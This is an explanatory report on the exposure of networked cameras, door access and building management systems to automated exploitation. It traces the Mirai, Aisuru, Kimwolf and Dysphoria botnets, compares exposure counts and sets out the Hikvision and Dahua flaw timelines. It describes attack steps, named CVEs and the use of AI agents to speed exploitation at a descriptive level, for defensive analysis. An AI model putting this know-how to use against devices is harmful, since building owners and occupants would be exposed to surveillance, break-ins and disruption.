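# How exposed cameras, door access and building management systems are to cheap automated exploitation

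## What these systems are and how automated exploitation works

Networked cameras, door access control systems and building management systems are computers that record video, release locks, and run heating and cooling. For most of the last twenty years, this equipment ran on isolated networks that specialist engineers installed and IT departments rarely discussed, according to the IoT Security Foundation's *Building technology procurement guide* (2026). Almost every new system now shares the building's ordinary network and connects, directly or indirectly, to the internet. An outsider who finds a flaw in one model's software can therefore try to exploit it in every building that uses that model. In automated exploitation, a program finds devices with a known weakness and breaks into them without a person attending to each one.

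### An ordinary office building

An eight-storey office building might have a landlord, a few tenants and a contractor who manages the facilities. About sixty cameras cover the lobby, car park and stairwells. Each has a lens, a processor and firmware, the built-in software that an update replaces as a whole. The cameras send their video to a recorder, a box of hard disks in a ground-floor cupboard. Guards view and configure the cameras from a PC that runs camera management software. The landlord also has a phone app, which connects to cameras behind the building's firewall through a vendor relay, a cloud service run by the manufacturer.

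NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency, describes how a door access system checks a badge. The reader by the door passes the badge's data to a door controller, which checks it with the access control server. If the server approves, a control panel releases the lock. The server, on the premises or in the cloud, stores the list of people, their permissions and a log of every attempt. An attacker who takes over the server can open doors and may also be able to edit that log.

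The building management system, or BMS, controls heating, cooling and lighting. A sensor reports the temperature to a controller, which signals a unit in the air duct to let more or less air through. Controllers often exchange messages in BACnet, the most common building-control protocol. Software such as Niagara, a widely used platform, brings the separate systems together on one screen. A study for the internet-scanning firm Bitsight, *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), points out that BACnet traditionally does not check who is sending a message. A machine that can reach the controllers can therefore impersonate a legitimate one.

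Owners have good reasons to connect these systems. For example, if the energy software can read data from the door system, it can turn down the heating on an empty floor. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) warns in *Adopting a security-minded approach to building automation and control systems (BACS)* (2023) that an intruder in one system could use this link to cross to the other and change who may enter.

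The heating contractor, the lift company and the camera installer each keep some form of remote access so they can diagnose faults without visiting the building. Often a whole firm shares one login. The IoT Security Foundation lists this as a red flag, because nobody can revoke the login when one engineer leaves or find out afterwards who used it. SecurityBrief UK reported that these connections can also stay open long after a project has ended. In the crudest arrangement, the installer opens the firewall to outside connections, which lets anyone on the internet reach the device.

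### Why the equipment ages unpatched

NIST estimates that office computers last 3 to 5 years and operational equipment lasts 10 to 15, sometimes longer. Bertolin, a sales manager at the manufacturer Johnson Controls, estimates in *How to mitigate the risks of outdated BAS hardware, software and tools* that building automation lasts 10 to 30 years. Umbelino estimates 20 to 30 years for industrial control hardware. These are rules of thumb for different kinds of equipment, and a camera lasts closer to 10 years.

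Vendors often support building products for much less time than owners use them. The IoT Security Foundation says many of these products stop receiving updates within three to five years. A product reaches its end of support on the date the vendor issues its last security fix. If an owner installed a controller in 2016 with five years of updates and plans to use it for fifteen, any flaw found in it from 2021 to 2031 stays unpatched.

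Even when a fix exists, someone has to install it, and in most buildings it is unclear who. Corporate IT has a team, but NPSA notes that responsibility for building controls is often split among the landlord, tenants, facilities manager and outside contractors. In proceedings from the US National Academies, a speaker named Gomes said that design engineers are not responsible for vetting the security of what they install, IT departments are busy with e-mail and file servers, and the price of a second, separate network deters owners. Sean Tufts of the security firm Claroty told CIO Dive that IT staff "typically have no idea what's happening" on a badge reader or a camera system. The facilities staff do know, but nobody trained them to think about network attacks.

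Sometimes nobody can log in to a camera, so its owner cannot apply even a free, well-publicised update. In *AI will not fix a governance problem in your camera estate*, Zorz (2026) asked Rob Janssens, a security director at the camera maker Hikvision, what happens in year six, when the installer has gone out of business and the administrator passwords are lost. Janssens called the situation "more common than the industry would like to admit". A manufacturer has an obvious interest in blaming installers, but Janssens did accept that makers should design cameras whose owners can recover control by themselves.

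Other updates need an engineer on site with a laptop. The IoT Security Foundation warns buyers that in these cases, "In practice, the system will not be patched." Its guide offers advice, not measurements, but consultants who inspect buildings describe much the same thing. Kroll's *OT Security Lessons from the Trenches* (2025) reports devices still running past their end of support, and systems that may never get an update.

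Owners also have some good reasons to leave these systems unchanged. NIST says that both the vendor and the owner should test an update before it is installed, and that owners must often schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. Support may come from a single vendor, who can withdraw it if the owner adds another company's security software. NIST's guidance covers power stations as well as offices, and the argument is much weaker for a lobby camera than for the cooling of a server room. Old controllers may also lack the computing resources for added protection, as *A critical review of cyber-physical security for building automation systems* (2022) explains.

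Security measures can also stop a building working. Gordon Skelton's *From IT Controls to Engineering Resilience* (Buildings, 2026) describes a hypothetical owner who adds encryption and device authentication to the heating controllers. Months later, someone forgets to renew the digital certificates, the controllers stop responding, and the same restrictions lock out the operators who try to intervene. BACnet has a secure version, but few buildings use it, and it generally needs new hardware and someone to manage its certificates.

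### From one flaw to a mass takeover

Between a programmer's mistake and ten thousand hijacked cameras lie five steps.

1. **Find a flaw.** Someone notices a mistake in the firmware that lets an outsider do what the designers never intended, such as skip the login.
2. **Make it usable.** Someone turns the mistake into code that works reliably on real devices.
3. **Find devices that have it.** The attacker needs the addresses of devices with the right model and firmware version.
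4. **Reach them.** The code has to get a connection to each device, through or around whatever firewall is there.
5. **Profit from them.** The attacker rents the devices out, spies through them, or demands money from their owners.

Finding devices was the first of these to become cheap. Since the late 2000s, commercial services have run internet scans, which contact very many internet addresses and record what answers. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) describes how anyone who pays for a small subscription can search the results. It also found that the services automatically match ordinary IT equipment to known flaws, but not industrial and building controls. For those, the user still has to read the model and version from the results and look them up, which is clerical work that a language model can do.

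A simple script can reach exposed devices by looping through internet addresses. To reach a device behind a firewall, an intruder first has to get into the network, perhaps with a contractor's stolen login, and then find a route through it to the device. Skilled people did most of that work by hand.

Attackers also partly automated making money from the devices they took over. A mass takeover usually produces a botnet, a set of hijacked devices that one operator controls together, for instance to flood a website with traffic. The same command works for a hundred devices or a hundred thousand. Extorting a particular landlord takes more thought, because the attacker has to work out what the equipment controls and how much losing it would cost.

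Scarce expertise was needed to find flaws and turn them into working exploits. A researcher had to extract the firmware, read machine code for an unfamiliar processor, and often buy the device to test on. Code that works on one firmware version may crash the next. Published attack code helps less than its volume suggests. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, reviewed more than 20,000 public exploits and write-ups in 2025, and its team's most common reason for rejecting a code repository is that it contains no exploit code (Peterson, 2026, *Death By 20,000 PoCs*). Fakes written by AI are also common now.

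Attackers have long had ways to work without experts. The Mirai botnet of 2016 got in by using factory-set passwords rather than a software flaw. Attackers can also wait for someone else to publish a flaw and count on owners not to patch it. If the firmware is up to date, they need a zero-day instead, a flaw that someone finds or uses before the vendor has a fix. Rodda and Mavroudis argue that this greatly raises the time and skill an attack requires. In a building that nobody patches, attackers can still use work that an expert published in 2018.

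Attackers also benefit because installers tend to set up every site the same way. An attack developed for one site therefore "generalizes cheaply to many others", as Umbelino puts it. He was writing about fuel-tank gauges, but camera installers also tend to repeat the same setup.

### Exposed, vulnerable and compromised

News reports on this subject often confuse counts of exposed, vulnerable and compromised devices. An exposed device answers connections from the public internet, whether or not it has a known flaw. A vulnerable device has a flaw that an attacker could use, whether or not the attacker can reach it. A compromised device is one that an attacker has got into.

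Imagine a town with 1,000 cameras of one model, for which the vendor has just fixed a serious flaw.

| Cameras | Number | Hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, old firmware | 120 | 70 |
| Exposed, updated firmware | 80 | 10 |
| Not exposed, old firmware | 480 | 5 |
| Not exposed, updated firmware | 320 | 0 |

Here 200 cameras are exposed, 600 are vulnerable to this flaw, and 85 are compromised. Only 120 are both exposed and vulnerable, and these are the ones that matter to an attacker with a scanner and working code. A headline could accurately use any of these four numbers. The compromised cameras include ten that were updated but had guessable passwords, and five behind firewalls that were reached by an intruder already inside the network.

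The number of cameras known to be vulnerable can also rise without any change to the cameras. If a researcher finds a new flaw in the updated firmware, the other 400 cameras turn out to have been vulnerable all along. When flaws are cheap to find, the same can happen to any exposed device whose owner thought it was safe.

Actual counts have other limitations. Rodda and Mavroudis found 68,243 exposed devices across fifteen industrial and building protocols, but some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. About 1,200 were factory controllers of a single model whose firmware still had a flaw made public in January 2018, more than seven years earlier. Those controllers are vulnerable, but we can't tell from their version numbers whether anyone has broken into them. Internet addresses also change, so a yearly total can count one device several times, which is why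 Umbelino prefers monthly figures.

Most published flaws are never used in an attack, so defenders watch a shorter list. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains a catalogue of flaws that attackers have been seen using, each called a known exploited vulnerability (KEV). Claroty (2025) studied more than 467,000 building management devices in 529 organisations and found that 75% of the organisations had devices with KEVs. The share of devices affected could be much lower, because an organisation counts towards the 75% if it has even one such device.

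### Which step holds attackers back

An AI agent is a language model that plans, runs tools, reads the results and continues without a person involved in each action. Attackers could use agents for any of the five steps, but cheap labour changes the outcome only where a shortage of labour was holding them back.

The figures for software in general suggest that a shortage of flaws was not the main limit on attacks. Flaw disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. In the first half of the year, known exploited flaws grew 10% on the previous six months while published flaws grew 45%, according to The Next Web. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in that half, or 1.4% of those published,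 down from 1.9% a year before. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI tools.

Google's analysts counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Greig quotes them as attributing the rise to fast weaponization "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They think attackers may be using language models to compare patched software with the previous version and work out an attack from the differences. This would help attackers exploit flaws sooner, without much changing how they search for new ones.

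Neither set of figures is about buildings, and buildings may well be undercounted. The statistics include only exploitation that somebody notices, and Kroll found that most building control installations have no central logging. More importantly, attackers' speed alone adds less risk for a landlord who never patches than for a company that patches its servers within a week, because the landlord has been at risk from slow attackers for years. Cheap labour might instead widen the range of devices that are attacked. A great many models of recorder, door panel and heating controller have old published flaws, and many sell in numbers too small to repay an expert's month of work. If an agent can do that work for a few dollars, those models become worth attacking.

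That is still a conjecture, but it can be tested by examining real attacks on this equipment to establish which step limited the attackers in each case and whether cheap AI labour removes that limit. If they got in with a factory password, or with a flaw that had been public for five years, being better at finding flaws would have gained them little.

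## Mirai and the botnets that followed it

For almost four months in 2016, the Mirai botnet spread only by guessing factory-set passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, a paper by Antonakakis, April and colleagues presented at the 2017 USENIX Security conference, tracks the botnet from August 2016 to February 2017.

### How Mirai spread

A device infected with Mirai contacted random internet addresses, looking for one that answered on Telnet, an old remote-login service. It then tried ten username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62. If a pair worked, the device reported it to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then began scanning too. Restarting an infected camera removed Mirai but did not change the camera's password.

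Mirai's first scan came from a single rented server on 1 August 2016. The botnet infected about 11,000 devices within ten minutes of appearing and 64,500 within 20 hours. The number doubled roughly every 75 minutes, which is slow for a worm. Blaster, which attacked ordinary computers, doubled every nine minutes. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that Mirai spread more slowly because the devices had weak processors and connections, because guessing passwords from a short list often failed, or because the installing program could not keep up.

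The researchers measured the botnet by monitoring a block of 4.7 million internet addresses and recording what tried to contact them. A shortcut in Mirai's code made its scans recognizable, and over seven months the researchers saw them coming from 55.4 million addresses. Devices' addresses could change, so to avoid counting the same device repeatedly, the researchers counted those scanning at the start of each hour. This count was 200,000 to 300,000 in September, 600,000 at its peak in late November and about 100,000 by the end of February.

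Nobody knows exactly how many of the infected devices were cameras. The researchers looked up the infected addresses in an internet scan, but they could identify only about a third of the responses. Cameras and recorders made up at least 37% of the devices that answered on an encrypted web page, 9% of those that answered on Telnet, and under 1% of those that answered on file transfer. Early news reports described Mirai as mostly cameras and recorders. The study also found many home routers, probably because later versions of the malware targeted different devices.

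### The attacks and the copies

Mirai's operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices send traffic to one target until it stops responding. On 21 September 2016 they hit the blog of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters such traffic, says about 0.1 gigabits per second can overwhelm a website. Antonakakis and colleagues checked 12,847 of the attacking addresses and found that they had seen 96% of them scanning.

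The French hosting company OVH reported an even larger attack that month, about 1 terabit (1,000 gigabits) per second from 145,000 devices. Bursztein, in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, points out that OVH did not take part in the study, so its figure is harder to check. On 21 October another Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, which translated website names into internet addresses for its customers. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter became hard to reach. Only 71% of the attacking addresses matched this time, so other hijacked devices may have joined in. The attacker also targeted PlayStation and Xbox servers, and the researchers concluded that the target was probably online gaming and that Dyn's other customers were collateral damage.

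On 30 September, between the attacks on Krebs and Dyn, Mirai's author posted its source code on a hacking forum. By the end of February the researchers had found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, and recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets. Some operators attacked each other's servers.

Improving the code did not reliably produce a bigger botnet. The researchers estimated each botnet's size from how often its devices looked up their control server, as recorded at one large US internet provider. One operator who kept adding passwords ranked 19th out of 33. The largest botnet, which attacked Dyn, used malware that showed no sign of development.

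### Adding software flaws

On 26 November 2016 a new version of Mirai began exploiting a flaw in home routers, which brought the botnet to its peak of 600,000 infected devices. Bursztein recounts that its buggy code knocked some 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline while trying to take them over. The company quickly updated the routers remotely, and infections declined. The man behind this version later admitted in court that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack a competitor.

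Many later botnets both guessed passwords and exploited published flaws. Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth* cites a count of 116 branches of the Mirai family. One of them, Satori, infected more than 260,000 routers through a flaw. Trend Micro's *The Industrialization of Botnets* describes how the operators of another botnet, RondoDox, try many exploits on each address in case one works, without checking what kind of device they have found. It also reports a sharp increase in attempts to exploit recorders.

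Attackers are still reusing Mirai's code. Evooo1Bot, active since July 2026, takes its attack functions from Mirai and adds password guessing and exploits for known flaws. Fortinet's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026) names ten of these flaws, with catalogue numbers from 2007 to 2025. Most are in routers, and one is in a remote-control unit for industrial sites.

### Why the counts disagree: Eleven11bot

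In early 2025 the network company Nokia reported a new botnet, Eleven11bot, made up mainly of cameras and recorders. Three organisations soon published very different estimates of its size. TechSpot compared them, and the table adds the basis for each.

| Organisation | Devices | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowserver Foundation | over 86,000 | A response thought to be a sign of infection |
| Nokia | about 30,000 | Addresses seen attacking, plus Nokia's own scans |
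| GreyNoise | under 5,000 | Estimated number of devices in use with the flaw |

GreyNoise (2025), a company that records scanning and attack traffic, explained that the largest count of compromised devices was wrong because the supposed sign of infection was part of the normal remote-management software on HiSilicon-based devices, which many brands sell under their own names. An uninfected recorder gave the same response as a hijacked one, so investigators had in effect counted exposed devices as compromised.

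GreyNoise's ceiling of 5,000 devices was also uncertain, because it was an estimate that relied partly on a 2024 security advisory. The company had checked about 1,400 suspect addresses and seen 1,042 of them scanning or attacking, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that it conceded the true total could be higher. Nokia stood by its figure of 30,000, which came from attack traffic rather than the misread response. The two companies never settled the difference in public, so the safest reading is that Eleven11bot had at least a thousand devices and probably far fewer than 86,000.

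### Aisuru

The size of Aisuru, the botnet behind most of the record attacks of 2025, is also uncertain. *The Most Powerful Ever?* (2025), by the Chinese security laboratory XLab, put it at about 300,000 devices, while Cloudflare (2025) estimated 1 to 4 million. XLab drew on an anonymous informant and mentions a leaked screenshot of the operators' control panel showing just over 300,000 active devices. If Cloudflare worked from the addresses that attacked its customers, it may have counted some devices more than once as their addresses changed, which could explain part of the gap.

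According to the informant, three people ran Aisuru. One wrote the malware, one handled software flaws and one sold access. XLab could not verify who they were, but its own records of control servers and attacks fitted the informant's account.

In April 2025, the informant said, the flaw specialist broke into the server that distributed updates for Totolink routers. Any router that requested new firmware could then receive malware, which put owners who kept their routers updated at risk. The botnet soon passed 100,000 devices, and its operators had to work overtime to set up enough control servers.

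Most of Aisuru's other methods were much less original. XLab listed 14 of the flaws it used. Six were in cameras or recorders, and three dated from 2013. The group had been using another, a zero-day in Cambium routers, for more than a year. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) also lists firewalls and rented cloud servers among the machines involved.

Aisuru's attacks grew from 5.8 terabits per second in April to 11.5 in September. In November, a botnet that The Hacker News (2026) calls AISURU/Kimwolf launched a 35-second attack that reached 31.4 terabits per second, about fifty times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs.

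### Kimwolf and devices behind firewalls

Kimwolf began as an offshoot of Aisuru in the second half of 2025 and infected mainly Android TV boxes. FastNetMon's *Kimwolf* (2025) cites XLab's count of more than 1.8 million devices.

Kimwolf grew this large by reaching devices that were not directly exposed to the internet. Residential proxy services let customers send traffic through other people's home connections. *Kimwolf v7*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, explains that the botnet's operators used these services to get inside home networks and look for TV boxes that the manufacturer had shipped with a debugging function switched on and no password. The home router's firewall did not block them, because the connection came from a device already behind it.

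Other botnets soon copied the method. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the security firm Synthient made the weakness public on 2 January 2026, which slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that several newer botnets then began competing for the same devices. A building's cameras could be at risk in much the same way if they share a network with a TV box in a meeting room, because an intruder who controls the box can try the cameras' passwords from inside the network. However, Unit 42 describes a botnet of TV boxes, not of cameras compromised this way.

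### Takedowns

Defenders took down Kimwolf's control servers twice in December 2025. By early February, Unit 42 had found a new version with two replacement ways to locate its servers. One looked up their addresses on a public blockchain, where defenders have no domain company to ask for a seizure, and the other used the anonymity network Tor.

On 19 March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four had hijacked more than three million devices, mostly equipment such as recorders, web cameras and routers. The operators rented the botnets to other criminals, some of whom demanded money from their victims. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa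 man in May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. He faces charges in Canada and the United States.

It is hard to tell how much this helped. Cloudflare blocked about 130 attacks above 1 terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. Its third-quarter report (Cloudflare, 2026) suggests that the fall may reflect the March operation. But the sixfold rise came immediately after that operation, and the third-quarter count was still nearly twice that of the first. Part of the rise may have had little to do with hijacked cameras, because attackers were moving to methods that bounce traffic off other people's servers. The later fall is even harder to explain because a separate 21-country operation targeted attack-for-hire services in the first half of the year.

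JackSkid already had a successor, Dysphoria. XLab's *Botnet Rising Star* (2026) traces Dysphoria back through JackSkid's code and reports that it, too, now finds its control servers through a blockchain. Shadowserver's *Dysphoria Botnet Special Report* (2026) counted about 296,000 compromised devices in August, roughly as many as Mirai had in September 2016. According to a notice on an Azerbaijani government site, *Large-scale activity of “Dysphoria” botnet targeting IoT devices detected* (2026), Dysphoria's targets include routers and surveillance cameras, and it gets in by guessing passwords and using known flaws.

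### The same weakness ten years later

In spring 2026 Alec Jaffe, a student intern at the SANS Internet Storm Center, reviewed logs from a honeypot. Jaffe (2026), in *[Guest Diary] Compromised DVRs and Finding Them in the Wild*, describes an intruder who logged in over Telnet with a default password, ran ten commands to prepare for installing malware, and left, all in less than two seconds. The attack was almost certainly automated, given its speed.

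The connection came from another victim, an eight-camera recorder in Spain. Its firmware appeared to date from August 2014 or earlier, two years before Mirai. People had been reporting its address as a source of attacks since November 2025.

Jaffe then wrote a script, with help from Google's Gemini model, to look for more. An internet scan listed 5,313 exposed devices that matched the recorder. A free service limited him to checking the first 1,000, and 38 of those had abuse reports from the previous 90 days. If the same share held for the rest, about 202 of the 5,313 would be compromised. Jaffe calls this estimate highly conservative, since it misses any hijacked recorder that nobody has reported. It could also be too high, because the reports identify addresses rather than devices. The first 1,000 results were not a random sample.

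The login is weaker evidence than it seems, because honeypots are built to let attackers in. It's also unclear how the Spanish recorder was hijacked. But attackers clearly still find guessing passwords worthwhile, since both Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot do it. The recorder also shows how long such equipment can stay online. Bans on default passwords mostly apply to new products, so they would not have changed the login on a recorder from 2014.

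### How much skill was needed

Controlling a few hundred thousand devices took very little skill. Mirai's creators, one of whom was a university student, had to write an efficient scanner. After they published the code, other people could run their own versions with few or no changes. Customers who rented a botnet needed even less knowledge. KrebsOnSecurity's sources named two prime suspects in the Kimwolf case, one of whom was 15.

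Skill mattered more when operators wanted to grow beyond that. Botnets compete for the same poorly protected devices, and their malware often removes a rival's. XLab describes Aisuru and another botnet, Rapperbot, fighting over recorders that run NVMS9000, the same software that Eleven11bot exploited. An operator who finds a new way in gets devices that nobody else has taken. The router flaw of November 2016 roughly doubled the number of Mirai infections, the Totolink break-in made Aisuru one of the largest botnets of its time, and the route through proxy services gave Kimwolf well over a million devices.

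Hijacking old cameras was already nearly free, so cheap AI labour would add little to it. AI could matter more for finding new flaws, which was the job of Aisuru's specialist. If an AI agent can find them in recorders and routers, botnet operators no longer need such a specialist, and they can also hijack devices that resist the old passwords and the published flaws.

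## Hikvision and Dahua cameras: how many are reachable and how slowly they are patched

Two Chinese manufacturers, Hikvision and Dahua, made most of the cameras reachable from the public internet. Zukas (2026), in *Nearly 22,000 Live Cameras With No Login Required*, counted more than three million exposed cameras and recorders in May 2026. Of these, 21,786 were showing live video without requiring a login. Those open feeds are bad for privacy, but the three million matter more for automated exploitation, because an attacker who knows the right flaw can get past a login page.

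### How many cameras answer

Zukas works for Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, and took the totals from a public index of connected devices. Top10VPN's *Global Locations of Hikvision & Dahua Surveillance Cameras* gave an earlier count that looks much higher, with 6.3 million camera networks from the two companies outside China in September 2021, 4.8 million of them Hikvision's. But two months later Bruneau (2021), in *Hikvision Security Cameras Potentially Exposed to Remote Code Execution*, reported 3.2 million cameras, and the security company Rapid7 gave about 3 million for Hikvision.

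All three relied on the same commercial index, Shodan. The most likely reason for the gap is that Top10VPN pooled its search results over a month, so a recorder whose address changed could appear more than once. Top10VPN also left out China, which makes other explanations less likely. But it counted addresses, and a single address often belongs to a recorder with many cameras connected to it, so the number of cameras could be several times higher than any of these totals.

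Scans also differ in which ports they check. A device offers each of its services on a numbered port, and video streaming has a standard one. *Internet-Exposed RTSP* (2026), a study by the Dutch scanning company Modat, found 973,819 active services that used RTSP, the usual protocol for streaming from cameras. About 44% of them were not on the standard port. A scan of that port alone would find 28 times as many services in Taiwan as in Spain, but Modat's full count found less than four times as many.

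Modat found 797,153 internet hosts that had both a streaming service and a Hikvision login page. In its press release, Modat (2026) described these as hosts with "an open stream". But when Modat tested the 973,819 active services in its study, it obtained a picture without a login from only 8,074. Investigators in the Eleven11bot case made much the same mistake when they took an ordinary response for a sign of trouble.

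Roughly three million cameras are therefore exposed, and the apparent fall from 6.3 million is not evidence that owners have been taking cameras off the internet.

### Cameras that need no login

Zukas counted a feed as open if the index had already captured a still picture from it without a login. The study involved no password guessing, so cameras that still had their factory password counted as closed. The count of 21,786 is therefore a minimum for how many cameras a stranger could watch.

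The share of open feeds varies widely by device type. It was 45.6% for webcamXP, an old webcam program, and 27.1% for budget recorders of the "HiSilicon class", but only 0.06% for Hikvision and effectively zero for Dahua. Zukas attributes the low figures for Hikvision and Dahua to both companies requiring owners to set a password before using a new device, a requirement Hikvision introduced in its firmware around 2015.

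These rates may be slightly too low for Hikvision and Dahua. Zukas identified 9,746 of the open feeds only by their use of RTSP, and Modat found that just 4% of RTSP services reveal what product they run on. Some of those 9,746 feeds could come from Hikvision or Dahua cameras, but even if all of them did, the two companies' combined rate would still be below 0.4%, and the contrast with budget recorders would remain.

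Most of the open feeds were on the networks of home and mobile internet providers, and Zukas concludes that they come from people's homes. Many probably do, although a dentist or a small shop may well use the same providers. Modat's examples include the inside of a server facility and one shop's recorder with 358 open feeds. Someone planning a burglary could use such pictures to learn when a building is empty and which corners the cameras miss.

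### Why the totals cannot be subtracted

*Bitsight Identifies Thousands of Security Cameras Openly Accessible on the Internet* (Cruz, 2025) reported more than 40,000 open cameras a year before Zukas's count. The difference between the two totals would suggest that some 18,000 feeds closed in a year.

The American figures make that hard to believe. Cruz found roughly 14,000 open cameras in the United States. Zukas put the US share at 17%, which is about 3,700 cameras. Neither study explains why the number would fall by almost three quarters within a year.

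Differences in method explain it more easily. Bitsight scanned the whole internet for cameras that streamed over RTSP or through a web page, and retrieved live images. Zukas used pictures from somebody else's index and removed duplicates. Modat's count of 8,074 is lower still, partly because it covers only RTSP. The recorder with 358 feeds could also be counted as one open device or as 358 open feeds.

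Cruz told 404 Media in *40,000 Cameras, From Bird Feeders to Baby Monitors, Exposed to the Internet* that finding the real number of exposed cameras is "practically impossible", because each of the many brands and models needs its own test. The article also says the oldest unmaintained cameras seem to be dwindling as they fail or owners replace them, but Cruz's own report found no improvement since Bitsight's 2023 study. Somebody would have to run the same scan with the same tests every year to settle whether exposure is falling.

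### Closed feeds with open flaws

An open feed is usually the result of a setup mistake, which the owner can correct by setting a password, without the manufacturer's help. An unpatched flaw is a mistake in the firmware, so even a camera with a strong password can have one.

Three flaws from 2021 let an outsider attack cameras without logging in. Two of them bypass the login on Dahua devices, and the third lets the attacker run commands with full control on Hikvision devices. A Dahua camera with firmware from early 2020 and a twenty-character password would count as closed in Zukas's study, but an attacker would not need the password.

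Despite Dahua's near-zero rate of open feeds, attackers broke into more than 14,500 of its cameras in June and July 2026, partly by exploiting software flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Compromise More Than 14,500 Dahua Cameras in 35-Day CameraSwarm Campaign*.

### Two timelines from 2021

The Hikvision flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2021-36260. A researcher known as Watchful IP (2021) reported discovering it on 20 June 2021. Hikvision learned of it that month and said in a letter to its partners that it had worked with the researcher to check the repair. Hikvision (2021) released its security advisory on 19 September.

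A researcher who uses the name bashis reported the Dahua flaws, CVE-2021-33044 and CVE-2021-33045. The timeline in *Dahua Authentication bypass (CVE-2021-33044, CVE-2021-33045)* (bashis, 2021) begins on 13 June 2021 with a message to Dahua's security team. Nobody answered until the trade publication IPVM passed on a note. Dahua confirmed the flaws on 21 June and announced an advisory and new firmware on 1 September.

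The researcher then held back the technical details for another month, citing the risk of another "Dahua mass hack" in a 6 September notice that urged owners to update before 6 October (bashis, 2021, *Dahua CVE-2021-33044, CVE-2021-33045*). The Singapore government published its alert, *Vulnerabilities in Dahua's Cameras* (CSA Singapore, 2021), on 8 October, two days after the details became public.

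In the table, the days in the later rows run from the date of the fix.

| Event | Hikvision flaw | Dahua flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor learns of flaw | June 2021 (discovery: 20 June) | 13 June 2021 (first contact) |
| Advisory and fix | 19 September 2021, 91 days after discovery | 1 September 2021, 80 days after first contact |
| Attack code public | October 2021 | 6 October 2021 (35 days) |
| Early exploitation attempts on record | 15 November 2021 (57 days) | 14 October 2023 or earlier (773 days) |
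| KEV listing | 10 January 2022 (113 days) | 21 August 2024 (1,085 days) |
| Count of unpatched devices | July 2022: over 80,000 of 285,000 | – |
| Latest attempts on record | 24 October 2026 (1,861 days) | 10 November 2026 (1,896 days) |

Bruneau found early probes in honeypot logs that appeared to target this Hikvision flaw. By December 2021, a Mirai-based botnet called Moobot was using it to spread, according to ThreatDown's *Thousands of Hikvision video cameras remain unpatched and vulnerable to takeover*. Two months later, the attack was available as a ready-made module for Metasploit, a common security-testing toolkit.

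The date of the first attacks on Dahua cameras is less certain. The public database GCVE (2021) has updated its entry on the Hikvision flaw with reports from Shadowserver's honeypots, starting on 14 October 2023. The reports in its entry on the Dahua flaw, CVE-2021-33044, start on the same day. Attackers were already trying the Hikvision flaw two years earlier, so October 2023 is probably just when the data begin. The first attempts on Dahua cameras could have come within days of the researcher's publication.

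A KEV listing is also a poor guide to when attacks start. CISA (2024) added both Dahua flaws to its catalogue almost three years after the fix, once it had evidence of exploitation. Federal civilian agencies then had 21 days to act. A private landlord who patched only the flaws in the catalogue would have left the cameras vulnerable all that time.

AI could have done little to help the attackers on these timelines, because working code that anyone could copy was public within weeks of each fix. An AI agent might have worked out Dahua's flaws from the new firmware before the researcher fully disclosed them 35 days later. That would have hurt owners who were planning to update in September, but made no difference to those who still had not updated in 2022.

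### How many owners updated

The best-known count of unpatched cameras dates from July 2022, about ten months after Hikvision fixed the flaw. In *Thousands of Hikvision Cameras are still vulnerable and can be potentially exploited*, the security company CYFIRMA analysed a sample of 285,000 exposed Hikvision devices. SecurityWeek reports that more than 80,000 of them, or 28%, were unpatched. About 12,700 were in China, 10,000 in the United States and 4,800 in the United Kingdom, and more than 2,000 organisations were potentially at risk. CYFIRMA also saw people on criminal forums looking for partners to exploit the flaw.

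The 72% probably includes some models that never had the flaw, and may include devices that left the factory with newer firmware, so it is not the share of owners who installed the update. The 80,000 counts only devices in the sample, which covered roughly a tenth of the Hikvision devices that Rapid7 saw online. If the sample was typical, about 840,000 of the three million devices online were unpatched. That estimate leaves out every camera behind a firewall.

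In the latest figures, Shadowserver's honeypots recorded only 188 connections that tried to exploit the Hikvision flaw on 24 October 2026, and two that tried to exploit CVE-2021-33044 on 10 November. Honeypots see a small part of the internet's traffic, so we cannot use these counts to estimate how many cameras attackers reach in a day. The attempts do show that someone still thinks the flaws are worth trying, or at least has left a program running.

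### A flaw from 2017

Attackers have been trying an older Hikvision flaw, CVE-2017-7921, for even longer. It lets an outsider get past the camera's checks, gain higher privileges and read sensitive information. ThreatCluster's *Hikvision Vulnerability Allows Privilege Escalation for Malicious Users* dates the flaw's publication to 6 May 2017 and the first public attack code to April 2020.

CISA added the Hikvision flaw CVE-2017-7921 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue on 5 March 2026, 3,225 days after the flaw was published. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the SANS Internet Storm Center had described exploitation attempts more than four months earlier. A Hive Pro advisory (2026) lists the flaw with CVE-2021-36260 and CVE-2021-33044 among those used in a wartime campaign against cameras.

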